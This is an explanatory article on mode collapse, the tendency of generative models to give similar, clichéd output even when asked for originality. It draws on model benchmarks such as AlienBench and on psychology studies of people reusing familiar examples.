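# Why generative models often fail to give novel or original output when asked for it

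## What a request for novelty asks of a generative model

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, images, sound or video after training on large collections of existing material. Many people use them for creative work such as stories, poems, slogans and illustrations. A common complaint is that the results resemble one another, even when the user asks for something original. Researchers use the term mode collapse for this concentration on a few answers when many would be acceptable.

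Suppose a writer asks a chatbot for an original short story without stock names or a stock plot. Some of these stock elements are now well known. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models using plain requests such as "Write a story." Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one word from a set of just 11. A lighthouse appeared in about half of the stories, and a character called Elias in about a quarter.

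Asking a model to avoid clichés does not reliably make its output more original. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models and tried several instructions. Telling the model to avoid clichéd names brought no measurable gain, and on average a model's most common name still went to more than a fifth of its characters. Listing the model's own 20 most frequent names and forbidding them cut repetition considerably, but other names then became common. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for instance, named 44 characters Hemlock. A reader who saw only one of those stories would find no Elias in it and could reasonably conclude that the request had worked.

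### From prompt to text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole story is therefore a product:

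P(story | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × P(x₃ | prompt, x₁, x₂) × …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the successive tokens. Early choices affect later ones. For example, once "lighthouse" appears in the opening sentence, "keeper" becomes a likely word in the next.

Like the rest of the prompt, the word "original" shifts the model's probabilities, by an amount that depends on what the model learned to associate with such a word. It does not start a separate procedure that compares a draft with existing stories. The probabilities before an instruction shifts them are the model's prior, and a vague instruction may barely move a strong prior. Many current models first generate a passage of reasoning, in which they could list the clichés and then avoid them. But reasoning did not reduce the repetition of names in the four model families that Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested with and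 without it.

Users and developers can also change how the program draws from the probabilities. The usual setting is temperature, written T. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose three names have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, they become about 69%, 21% and 10%. At 0.5, the most likely name rises above 99%. Another common setting, top-p, limits the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, only the most likely name would remain.

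Raising the temperature is a crude way to get original output because it affects every token alike. It makes a rare name more likely, but also a wrong verb ending. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025), a large study of repetition in open-ended answers, notes that higher temperatures tend to produce incoherent text.

### What each stage of training changes

The prior comes from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of document, but it may respond to "Write an original story" with another homework question instead of a story.

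Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of requests with suitable replies, so that it answers a request instead of continuing the text. Preference tuning then raises the probability of answers that raters prefer. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers either train a second model to predict those choices and use its scores as a reward, or adjust the language model directly on the pairs, most famously with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Raters may also prefer familiar text to less familiar text that is equally good, which is known as typicality bias. In a further stage of reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, developers score them, often with an automatic check on mathematics or code, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In their usual form, both preference tuning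 and reinforcement learning score each answer by itself, so the score does not fall when the model gives many users the same answer.

Training stages can change how much a model responds to temperature. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, tested successive versions of OLMo 3 7B, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its intermediate stages. They left out the base model because it did not write coherent stories. For the other versions, an automatic judge compared a story with two candidates, one of them by the same version, and picked the candidate with the closer narrative. For the version with only supervised fine-tuning, the judge picked the same version's story 99.2% of the time at a temperature of 0.2 and 76.9% at 1.0. The versions with preference tuning and reinforcement learning barely responded to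 temperature. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a commentary on the website Gwern, makes the broader claim that temperature is useless after such training. The OLMo result is consistent with that claim, but one small model family is not enough to establish it.

Text-to-image models use a prompt differently. In the common diffusion design, one component converts the prompt into numbers, and the image model starts from random noise. It removes a little of the noise at each of many steps, using the encoded prompt to steer each step towards a matching image. Different starting noise produces a different image. A guidance setting controls how strongly the prompt steers the process, and a high value usually makes the images match the prompt more closely but vary less. Some other systems generate an image piece by piece, much as a language model generates text, and some services have a language model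 rewrite the prompt first. In all of these systems, the word "unusual" can affect the image only through the visual features the model learned to associate with it during training.

### Original compared with what?

People phrase requests for novelty loosely and may mean any of three different things: that the model should be original, avoid a named thing, or give something different each time. Novelty is always difference from some reference, and "be original" leaves the reference unstated.

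The most obvious reference point for novelty is the familiar examples of the category. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) uses this reference when it asks models to describe a creature from another planet. It scores ten features, such as locomotion and body symmetry, and gives a point for each that differs in kind from what is typical of animals on Earth. A creature that rolls gains a point for locomotion, but a five-legged dog does not, because it still walks on legs. Stating the reference clearly in the prompt evidently made a large difference. All ten models averaged at least 8.68 out of 10 when asked for a creature as different as possible from any on Earth, compared with averages between 2.16 and 6.88 under a plain prompt.

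A creature that scores high on that scale may have been memorised from the model's training text, which includes decades of science fiction. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen acknowledge that their scoring cannot distinguish memorised creatures from newly composed ones. Someone who wants an idea that nobody has written down needs to compare the output with the training text, or at least with a large sample of the web. The Creativity Index, an earlier measure, takes a similar approach by estimating how much of a text one could piece together from snippets already online. Few users can run such a check, and most developers do not publish their training data.

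The remaining reference is the set of answers that other users receive, from the same model or a rival one. Judging novelty against it can give a completely different result from using the other two. Hamilton and Mimno counted the name Elias 2.7 times per million words in a collection of contemporary English fiction, and 2,428 times per million in the stories that the models wrote. Elias is therefore a rather uncommon choice compared with published novels, but about the least original name available compared with chatbot output.

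A model that writes a single answer has no access to this last reference, because each request normally starts without a record of what the model told anyone else. The reader has no such record either. *Generative AI mode collapse* gives this as one reason the problem persists, since casual users see one polished answer and the loss of diversity shows only across many outputs. The same site's *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* similarly criticises the benchmarks of 2024, which graded each answer in isolation and so could not penalise repetition.

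Making each answer original does not prevent different users from receiving the same one. If many users send the same prompt and the model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, any two of them receive the same answer with probability Σ pᵢ². That is 5% for twenty equally likely names, but 81% if one name has a probability of 90% and the other nineteen share the rest equally. The sum does not depend on which name is most likely, so a model that replaces Elias with Hemlock at the same 90% produces as many duplicates as before. Spreading probability more evenly lowers the figure, as does some memory of earlier answers shared across users.

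Novelty is how far an output is from known examples, while diversity is how much a set of outputs differ from one another. Ten thousand descriptions of the same rolling crystal creature would be novel compared with Earth animals, but not diverse. Ten fairy tales with ten different well-worn plots would be diverse but not novel.

### What would count as compliance

A ban is the easiest request to check, because the forbidden item either appears in the output or doesn't, but it is also the narrowest. A model told "do not use the name Elias" can comply by picking another common name, so a user who wanted an unusual one has asked for too little.

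It is harder to judge whether a model has met a request to be original, because its answer can be new only in its wording. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) includes a prompt for an "original haiku" about incarceration. A model from the OLMo family opened with "Cold stone walls confine", and one from Meta's Llama family with "Cold steel walls confine". Both poems are new as strings of words, but to meet the request, a poem would have to differ from the usual poems on that theme in something that matters to the reader, such as the central image.

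Even then, the result can depend on the measure. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for metaphors on twelve topics, first plainly and then in five rewordings, one of which asked for an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés. The rewordings changed the models' language more clearly than their ideas. They spread the answers further apart in embedding space, where a program represents each text as a point and places similar texts close together. But the effective number of distinct ideas went from 3.34 to about 4 under two of the rewordings, a change that chance could explain.

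Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that similar answers are not necessarily a defect of the models. Under the plain prompt, 80.5% of the answers about time compared it to a river, a comparison people have made since Heraclitus. Without human answers to the same prompt, we can't tell whether the models are less varied than human writers or reflect them accurately. This is a fair objection to claims about what models do by default. It is weaker when the user has asked for no clichés, because a model that accurately reproduces human habits will also reproduce the clichés.

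A request for something different each time can be judged only across a set of answers, and only with a rule for what counts as different. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and new character names count as one. Under this rule, a model complies if, say, ten independent samples include many distinct answers. The task should be easier within one conversation, because the model computes its probabilities from text that includes its earlier answers. But when Thennal D K and Hatzel gave models all the earlier stories and asked for one as different as possible, the new stories still resembled one another more than they resembled human ones.

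### Cannot, or rarely does

A model that returns a typical answer may be unable to produce a good unusual one, because no reasonable prompt gives such an answer more than a negligible probability. Or it may be able to produce one but rarely do so. A small sample is not enough to distinguish these cases, because an answer with a probability of one in ten thousand has about a 1% chance of appearing in a hundred attempts.

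Matthews and Hamilton looked for rare answers in more than 1.1 million poems from 16 models. Every model used the word "light" in over 40% of its poems. Yet even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words, counting only rhymes at most two lines apart. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all rhymes, compared with about 12% in a much smaller collection of published human poems. Matthews and Hamilton call this laziness, and the evidence suggests that models can use a wider range of rhymes and words but rarely do. The case is weaker for originality in general. The prompts covered 248 subjects, which by itself draws out a wide vocabulary. Some of the rarest words were also accidents, such as "unrelentless" or the garbled "unwavsystem", so a word that a model almost never uses may be a mistake rather than a fresh choice.

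If a model already gives good unusual answers some probability, a better prompt or a different way of sampling may bring them out, and anyone can try these. Someone has to change the model if those answers have practically no probability.

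## Experiments on people who were told to be original

People also tend to fall back on the familiar when asked for something new. Psychologists have tested this for decades, mostly on university students, by asking them to invent animals, toys, words or designs and counting how many features of known examples reappear. The results let us compare generative models with people, and they show that different instructions to be original can have very different effects.

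### Animals from other planets

In the best-known task, from *Structured Imagination* (1994), the psychologist Thomas Ward asked students to imagine and draw an animal that lives on another planet. Almost all the creatures had the typical features of Earth animals that Ward checked for: bilateral symmetry (left and right halves that mirror each other), sense organs such as eyes, and appendages such as legs or wings. Ward used the term "structured imagination" to describe how people who invent a new member of a category reuse the typical features of the members they know. *AlienBench* gives language models much the same task.

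The students may have wanted their animals to look plausible, so Ward told some participants to use their wildest imagination and not to worry whether other people would believe in the animal. *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (Smith, Ward and Schumacher, 1993) reports that they still tended to draw symmetric creatures with sense organs and appendages. Ward found the same tendency in creatures invented by science-fiction writers, so lack of practice is not the whole explanation either. The writers are weaker evidence, though, because a novelist may want an alien that readers can easily picture.

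Ward's explanation is that people usually recall a particular animal and alter it, because this takes less effort than inventing a creature from first principles. Two of Ward's results support this. People told that the creature had feathers relied more on birds, and people who reported starting from a particular Earth animal drew less innovative creatures than others did. But the second result is only a correlation. Smith and colleagues point out that less creative people may both start from a known animal and draw a less innovative creature, without the first causing the second.

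A stronger instruction changed the details of the creatures but not their basic design. *Task Demands and Generative Thinking* (Ward and Sifonis, 1997) compared three groups of students. One group received no special instructions, and another had to make its creatures as wildly different from Earth animals as it could. Both groups nearly always drew symmetric creatures with standard senses and appendages, and were equally likely to do so. The students told to be wildly different introduced more variations, particularly in the number of sense organs and limbs. Whether they met the request depends on the measure. A creature with five eyes and nine legs is unusual, but the extra legs would add nothing to its score under the *AlienBench* rule.

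Ward and Sifonis gave the remaining students the more abstract task of imagining and describing things that might live on another planet, without at first asking for drawings or limiting them to animals. The creatures were again symmetric, but significantly more of them lacked the standard senses and appendages. Still, 75% of the group included these features. Broadening the category therefore moved people further from the standard body than telling them to imagine a wild animal did.

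The basic finding has held up outside Ward's laboratory. In *Creative Cognition*, Birdsell used a similar prompt about a creature on a distant planet and concluded that participants also relied on structured imagination.

### Copying from examples

In Ward's task, people supply their own examples from memory. Smith and colleagues supplied the examples, so they could test whether seeing an example causes people to copy it. In their first experiment, 94 students had 20 minutes to draw as many new creatures as they could, then 20 minutes to do the same for toys. The instructions ruled out anything that already existed. Before each task, about half of the students looked at three sample designs for 90 seconds. The sample creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail. The sample toys all involved a ball, electronics and vigorous physical activity.

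Students in both conditions produced about three designs per task, but those who had seen samples reused the samples' features more often. Their creatures had a tail 37% of the time, compared with 15% for students who saw no samples. Averaged over the three features, the rates were 24% and 11% for creatures, and 35% and 22% for toys. A second experiment, with 91 students, put 23 minutes between the samples and one of the tasks. The effect on creatures looked somewhat smaller after the delay, but the change could have been due to chance.

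Smith and colleagues then tested whether the students had copied on purpose, perhaps taking the samples as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. In a third experiment, they divided 80 students into four groups of 20 and showed the sample creatures to three of the groups. They told one of these three that such samples restrict people's creativity, and asked for ideas as different from the samples as possible. They told another that the samples were among the best ideas so far and that similar ones would be preferable.

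| Group | Creatures with a tail | Average for tail, antennae and four legs |
|---|---|---|
| No samples | 16% | 16% |
| Samples, no further instruction | 34% | 25% |
| Samples, told to differ from them | 53% | 33% |
| Samples, told to produce similar ideas | 62% | 44% |

Students asked for ideas similar to the samples copied more, so the other students had not already been trying to copy. Asking students to differ from the samples did not reduce copying. They copied slightly more than students given the samples without comment, though this difference could be chance. The groups of 20 were small, but the published statistics make it unlikely that the instruction to differ lowered copying by more than about four percentage points.

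However, the score covers only three features. A student could have kept the tail and changed everything else about the animal, much as Ward and Sifonis's "wildly different" group kept eyes but changed their number. A general request to differ did not remove these features, but the creatures may have become more original in other ways.

Trained designers also copy examples they have seen. In an earlier study that Smith and colleagues describe, Jansson and Smith (1991) asked engineering students and professional designers to design practical objects, such as a spill-proof disposable cup or a measuring cup for blind people. Those who had seen a sample design repeated its features, including unsuitable ones and ones they had been explicitly told not to use. If the sample lacked an important part, such as an overflow device, their designs tended to lack it too.

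Such instructions do sometimes work. Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005) also gave people design problems with flawed samples. People told to avoid the flaws produced designs about as similar to the sample as those of people who had never seen it, so the instruction removed the sample's influence but did not make the designs more original.

### Repeating what one has been told to avoid

Someone who copies an example against instructions may have forgotten it, or may remember it but fail to check the new idea against it. Marsh, Ward and Landau (1999) investigated this in *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task*, using invented words in four experiments with 332 participants. The researchers told participants that a computer program was producing new words to replace everyday ones and needed human contributions. For each category, such as fruit, participants saw six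 of the program's words and then made up their own.

The sample words followed hidden patterns. For example, every word for a fruit had one syllable and three letters and ended in "d". The instructions told participants not to copy or use any aspect of the samples. In the first experiment, their words still matched each rule of the pattern 37% of the time on average, compared with 16% for people who had seen no samples. When participants saw all six categories before inventing any words, the rates were 21% and 17%, a smaller difference but still more than chance would explain. By then they could recall almost none of the sample words, so a pattern can influence people even after they have forgotten the examples.

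People can copy samples without having forgotten them, however. In the third experiment, one group could see the samples while inventing words, and another had to rely on memory. Afterwards, both groups had to state the rules. The group with the samples in view gave 53% of them correctly, and the other group 43%. Although the first group knew more of the rules to avoid, it broke the ban about as often as the second, matching the rules 29% of the time compared with 28%.

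This is good but limited evidence that knowing about a forbidden feature is not enough to avoid it. Marsh and colleagues compared group averages and did not report whether individuals broke the rules they later stated. Because nearly every word had one, two or three syllables, some of the correct statements must have been guesses, and some matches must have been accidental.

A fourth experiment used categories whose real members share typical endings, such as pastas, painkillers and chemical elements. Participants who had seen real names such as "spaghetti" gave 33% of their invented names the category's usual ending, compared with 17% for people who saw no examples. People who had seen made-up names with other endings used the usual ending about 11% of the time, but they reused some of the unusual endings they had seen.

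People also repeat entire ideas. Marsh and colleagues describe an earlier study by Marsh, Landau and Hicks (1997), in which small groups suggested ways to improve their university and to reduce traffic accidents. A week later, each participant had to give four ideas on each topic that nobody had offered the first time. About 20% of these ideas repeated old ones. When the same people then sorted a list of ideas into old and new, they mistook old ideas for new ones in only a few per cent of cases. They could recognise old ideas when asked to, but sometimes failed to while trying to think of new ones.

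Psychologists call this unintended copying cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism. Marsh and colleagues favour the explanation that source monitoring fails, meaning that people do not check where an idea came from because inventing takes up their attention. Trying to avoid forbidden material may also bring it to mind, just as people told not to think of a white bear end up thinking of one. Stricter instructions reduced the repetition in the 1997 study but did not eliminate it, which suggests that people were trying to comply and could do somewhat better with more effort.

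### What helps people

Under other conditions, asking people to be creative has a clear effect. Nusbaum, Silvia and Beaty (2014), in *Ready, set, create*, call the benefit of telling people to "be creative" one of the oldest findings in creativity science. Most of the evidence comes from tests of divergent thinking, in which people give many answers to an open question, such as what one could do with a brick. O'Hara and Sternberg (2001) also found that students told to be creative wrote more creative essays.

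The largest summary of these experiments is *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance* (Said-Metwaly, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 165 results from 38 studies. Explicitly telling people to be creative raised their scores slightly, by 0.26 standard deviations, across all measures of creative performance. Originality alone rose by 0.83 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who received the instruction would score higher on originality than about 80% of those who did not.

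In the analysis, people told to be creative gave more original answers, but the instruction did not reliably change how many answers they gave or how many different categories those answers covered. The estimate for categories was very uncertain, so it does not rule out that the instruction widens the range of ideas people explore.

The figure for originality is probably too high. Said-Metwaly and colleagues found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results are more likely to be published, although they note that one extreme study may have caused the pattern. They also rated 25 of the 38 studies as weak. Among college students, the group used in most creativity experiments, the gain in originality was only 0.50 and could have been due to chance. The type of task also matters. *Effects of Explicit Instruction to “Be Creative” Across Domains and Cultures* (Chen, Kasof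 and colleagues, 2005) tested 248 American and 278 Chinese students and found larger benefits in artistic and mathematical tasks than in verbal ones.

These studies used different comparison groups and measures from the experiments on creatures and invented words, which may explain the different results. In a standard test of divergent thinking, people without the special instruction may only know that they should give many answers, so they have little reason to discard an ordinary one. An instruction to "be creative" therefore gives them new information about the goal. In the experiments by Smith and colleagues, every student already had instructions to draw "new and different creatures", so a further request to differ added less information. Tests of divergent thinking also often reward answers that few other participants give or that judges find original. An alien with nine legs could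 do well by either standard while keeping the basic body of an Earth animal.

In a separate analysis of 12 studies, Said-Metwaly and colleagues found that longer time limits also raised originality, by 0.89 standard deviations. They argue that people think of common answers first and reach unusual ones only after using those up.

Another approach is to change how people think about the task. Ward, Patterson and Sifonis (2004) again asked participants to imagine life on another planet. They encouraged some to think of specific Earth animals and others to think more abstractly, such as about what a living thing would need to survive there. Those who thought abstractly produced more original creatures. This fits Ward's explanation well, because someone who starts from a dog has already settled on eyes, while someone who starts from the need to sense danger can still consider other senses. Thinking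 abstractly also gives people a way to get past the first animal that comes to mind, which a request for wildness does not.

### Do the tasks invite familiar answers?

These tasks may themselves lead people to known examples. The word "animal" brings Earth animals to mind and also limits what counts as a good answer. A motionless crystal would be very different from a dog, but a participant might reasonably doubt that it was an animal. This objection applies especially to the study by Smith and colleagues, whose instructions described a planet "just like Earth", where four legs and a tail are a sensible choice. The wording of the tasks could explain why creatures in general resemble Earth animals, but not why students who saw the samples drew more tails than students who read the same description without seeing any samples.

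People in Ward and Sifonis's abstract group, whose instructions didn't use the word "animal", departed from the standard body more often, so the wording accounts for some of the effect. It is unlikely to account for all of it, because three quarters of the group still included standard senses and appendages. Even "things that might live on another planet" may remind people of aliens from films, which often have eyes and limbs.

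Dennis and Little made the objection explicitly in *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* and tried to reduce the problem by using abstract shapes. Participants saw a group of shapes that supposedly belonged to one category and had to produce another member. Dennis and Little expected a shape that did not fit the others to lead to more imaginative answers, but it did not. Participants did give significantly more imaginative answers when they had to explain their thinking before and during the task. Perhaps explaining a choice makes people notice that they are about to repeat something, which would fit the idea that inventors fail to check their sources, but the experiment did not test this directly.

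### Invention as sampling from what one knows

Jern and Kemp (2013), in *A probabilistic account of exemplar and category generation*, offer a mathematical description of how people invent new members of a category. They propose that a person's knowledge of a category is a probability distribution over its possible members. To invent a new member, the person first learns the distribution from known examples and then draws from it. Jern and Kemp's everyday example is a salad made of a green, a vegetable and a protein. Inventing one is like rolling three weighted dice, one for each part, and a mix of arugula, squash and tofu may come up even if the cook has never seen it. If the parts are independent, the probability of the whole is

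P(new salad) = P(green) × P(vegetable) × P(protein).

The result can be new as a combination although every part of it is familiar.

The same reasoning gives a simple model of the imagined animals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person drawing on their knowledge of animals gives a new creature eyes 95% of the time, and that 90% of the creatures with eyes have exactly two. Then 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of all the creatures have two eyes, 9.5% have some other number, and 5% have none. Now suppose that asking for something wildly different lowers the 90% to 40% but doesn't change the chance of having eyes. Then 57% of the creatures have one eye or more than two, but still only 5% have none.

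This matches what Ward and Sifonis found, but the sampling account does not predict it. The account describes where new ideas come from, but does not explain why an instruction would change the number of eyes more readily than whether there are any. That would require a further theory of how a request changes the probabilities.

Jern and Kemp tested their account by teaching people an invented category. In each of two experiments, 30 students studied cards that supposedly showed the genomes of flu strains, each with four letters arranged in a circle. The letters formed two pairs, and the cards showed eight of the 16 possible combinations of pairs. The students then guessed three more strains that were likely to appear. In both experiments, 57% of the guesses were among the eight missing combinations, although the letters on the cards allowed about 65,000 arrangements. When some pairs had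 appeared more often on the cards, students used those pairs more often, and their most common guess combined the two most frequent pairs.

These results count against the simplest version of Ward's account, in which a person copies one known example and changes a detail. Changing a single letter would usually break up a pair, and students mostly kept the pairs whole. Those who drew their guesses on a tablet also tended to write one complete pair, pause, and then write the other. However, Jern and Kemp acknowledge that copying an example and then swapping a whole part would also fit their results, and that for some categories this procedure is mathematically equivalent to their own.

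In two further experiments, students invented a whole category instead of a single member. They saw two types of crystal in which, for example, the longer crystals also had stronger colours, and then designed a third type. Each type they had seen came in a single hue, and most students gave their own crystals nearly uniform hues too. Most also kept the relation between length and colour strength, even when Jern and Kemp made them use a range of lengths they had not seen before. People can therefore carry over an abstract pattern without copying any single example, and a check for copied items would not detect this.

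No one asked these students to be original. Those in the flu experiments had to guess what was likely to appear, which is closer to a plain prompt than to a request for something unusual. The experiments support the idea that sampling describes ordinary invention, but they don't show how far people can move away from sampling on purpose.

There are signs that people can deliberately vary their answers to some extent. If each guess were an independent draw, the combination of the two rarest letter pairs should have been the least common of the eight, but students produced it about as often as several others. Several students explained that they had tried to balance the letters. Those who designed crystals also spread them over the full range of lengths more evenly than independent draws would. They could see what they had already made and choose the next item to fill a gap, which a chatbot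 normally cannot do across separate conversations.

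## Creativity tests from psychology given to models

Language models usually do well on the creativity tests that psychologists designed for people. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) reviews research since 2018 and reports that models beat the average person in most independent comparisons of divergent thinking, by roughly 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. It also reports that this lead depends partly on how many answers a model gives, and that the most creative people still do better than models.

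### Alien creatures from ten models

For *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen gave Ward's creature task to ten models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each model wrote 30 descriptions for each of six prompts, for a total of 1,800 across the ten models. Three other models judged every creature on ten features: symmetry, sense organs, movement, body plan, covering, reproduction, source of energy, communication, habitat and nervous system. A feature earns a point only for a difference in kind, so an omitted feature scores 0. A creature's score is the sum of these points, averaged over the judges.

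One of the published examples, by GPT-6 Astra, shows how strict the rules are. The "lanternback" is about the size of a small horse and walks on six legs through the fog of a planet where it is always twilight. Glass plates along its spine light up in sequence when it runs. Its movement scores 0 because it still uses legs. It also scores 0 for having a head and a body with matching sides, living on the ground, mating and bearing young, and signaling with light, which counts as ordinary visual communication. Its nervous system scores 0 because the text does not mention it.

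The lanternback finds its way by heat and vibration instead of sight, which should earn a point for sense organs. Two other features might each earn a point. Its plates are made of "biological glass", but the rules require a covering that is "fundamentally non-biological". Microbes in the plates harvest light, but they supply only a small part of the animal's food. A reader could therefore count one, two or three points. The judges' average was 2.67, so at least one judge counted three or more. Most of what makes the lanternback inventive, such as the ring of stones it arranges to detect approaching footsteps, doesn't affect the score.

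The six prompts produced very different results:

| Prompt | Lowest model average | Mean of the ten models | Highest model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: imagine a creature on an alien planet | 2.16 | 4.1 | 6.88 |
| The same, with full detail about its biology | 2.16 | 5.1 | 7.27 |
| A planet with no light | 2.37 | 4.0 | 7.11 |
| A planet with ten times Earth's gravity | 0.34 | 2.2 | 4.18 |
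| A planet with oceans of ammonia | 3.67 | 5.2 | 5.94 |
| As different from any Earth creature as possible | 8.68 | 9.3 | 9.87 |

An exotic setting did not reliably make the creatures more unusual. High gravity lowered the scores of nine of the ten models, perhaps because it suggests a low, heavy animal with sturdy legs. Explicitly asking for a creature different from those on Earth more than doubled the average score. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, had the lowest score under the plain prompt but rose to 8.82 when asked to differ, slightly above Ministral 3 14B, the model with the highest score under the plain prompt. A model's default answer is therefore a poor guide to how original it can be when the prompt names what to differ from.

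### The comparison with people

Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen also gave the plain prompt to 100 people, whose creatures averaged 1.93 departures. All ten models scored higher, although GPT-6 Luna's lead could have been due to chance.

The other models' lead is hard to interpret because longer descriptions mention more features and so have more chances to score. The people were paid crowd workers who had to write at least 100 words and had little reason to write more. Their instructions asked for details about the creature's body, how it moves and how it senses its environment. People departed from what is typical of Earth most often in sense organs, body plan and movement, at rates between 27% and 48%. The rates were 5% to 7% for reproduction, communication and the nervous system, which the instructions did not mention. Many participants may have left these features out, and the rules treat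 an omission as typical of Earth.

Length is a less convincing explanation for why the models' scores jumped when they were asked to differ. Asking for full biological detail raised their average by only about one point, while asking them to differ raised it by more than five.

This jump is much larger than the effect of a similar instruction on people. The students whom Ward and Sifonis told to be wildly different mostly varied the number of eyes and limbs, while the models changed the basic design. When asked to differ, Claude Opus 5.5 produced creatures in which the judges found an average of only 0.18 typical features, so at most 18% of them can have kept the mirrored halves that nearly all the students drew.

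However, this comparison combines two separate experiments. *AlienBench* did not ask its human participants to be as different as possible, so it cannot show how they would have scored with that instruction. The 1997 study asked students for drawings and used different scoring rules. The difference is large enough to suggest that models respond more strongly to this kind of request, but a proper test would give people and models the same instruction and score them by the same rules.

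Small changes in wording can also affect scores. When Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen asked for an "organism" on "a planet other than Earth" instead of a "creature" on "an alien planet", all ten models scored higher, and the average rose from 4.1 to about 6.5. This resembles the result for Ward and Sifonis's abstract group, who imagined "things" instead of animals. Several words changed at once, though, so it is unclear which of them raised the scores.

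### What a high score leaves open

The models may have reused creatures from science fiction. Unlike the human participants, they were not instructed to avoid creatures from books, films or games.

The scores also depend entirely on the three judges, because no human checked the labels. The judges agreed closely on total scores, with a reliability of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Reliability was only 0.42 for sense organs, the feature on which both people and models departed most often.

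*AlienBench* also did not measure how much the creatures resembled one another. The second published example, by Ministral 3 14B, is a flying creature that scored 6.00, more than twice the lanternback's score. Yet both creatures are translucent, glow, and live in the permanent twilight of a planet that always keeps the same side towards its star. These similarities do not affect either score. Two examples cannot establish a pattern, but Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen have released all the descriptions, so other researchers could look for one.

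### Original answers that resemble one another

An earlier study, *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025), did compare the answers with one another. It gave three creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. The Alternative Uses Task asks for creative uses of a common object, such as a fork. In Forward Flow, the respondent starts from a given word and repeatedly writes the next word that comes to mind. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. For the main comparison of similarity, the study used only seven models, each from a different developer, so that related models from the same developer would not make the group look more uniform.

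They scored originality by how far an answer lies from the prompt in embedding space, or, for the ten unrelated words, how far the words lie from one another. To measure how much respondents differed, they turned each respondent's full answer to a prompt into a vector and calculated the distance between every two respondents:

distance = 1 − cos(a, b).

Here a and b are the two vectors, and cos(a, b) is the cosine of the angle between them. A distance of 0 means the vectors point in the same direction, and values near 1 mean the answers have little in common.

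| Test | Originality: models | Originality: people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses Task | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Models scored higher than people for originality on two of the tests and lower on Forward Flow. On all three, the models' answers were much more alike than people's. On the Alternative Uses Task, models led in originality by only about 0.1 standard deviations, while people led in variety by 2.2. The journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), reaches the same conclusion. Asking a different chatbot would therefore add less variety than asking another person.

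Asking for more creativity helped somewhat. Wenger and Kenett told the models to be as "novel, original, and bold as possible" and promised them $200 for the highest score. On the Alternative Uses Task, originality rose from 0.711 to 0.754, and the average distance between models rose from 0.459 to 0.576. Wenger and Kenett stress that this distance is still far below the human figure, but the increase closes about 42% of the gap. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also increased the distance slightly, to 0.492, and barely lowered their originality. These measures may therefore respond partly to changes in wording that have little to do with creativity.

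Part of the gap between people and models also comes from how the answers are written. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, which cuts the gap roughly in half. The remaining gap supports their conclusion that models resemble one another in substance.

Schaeffer and colleagues warn that answers to the same prompt can have similar embeddings even when they express different ideas. This problem affects Wenger and Kenett's comparison less than most, because people answered the same prompts as the models. The comparison would still exaggerate the difference between models and people if models, unlike people, share a writing style.

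### Tests of newer models

The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with Wenger as a co-author, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and compared those from different developers that came out at around the same time. On the Alternative Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the oldest models to below 0.40 among the newest. On 100 varied open-ended requests from real users, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

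The prompt for the Alternative Uses Task told models to be as original and unexpected as possible, so newer models gave more similar answers even when explicitly asked for originality. The study included no new human participants and collected only one answer per model to each prompt. Patel and colleagues embedded each list of uses as a single text and did not control for length, so changes in how many uses models list, or how they phrase them, could also have affected the distances. Smaller distances between models do not show that any single answer has become less original, so they do not establish the researchers' suggestion that models are becoming less creative.

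*IDEAFix* (2026) studied ways to move models away from their usual ideas and found a similar split. Specific briefs, keywords and prompting strategies made individual ideas more novel, but different models still proposed similar solutions, most of them digital or technological.

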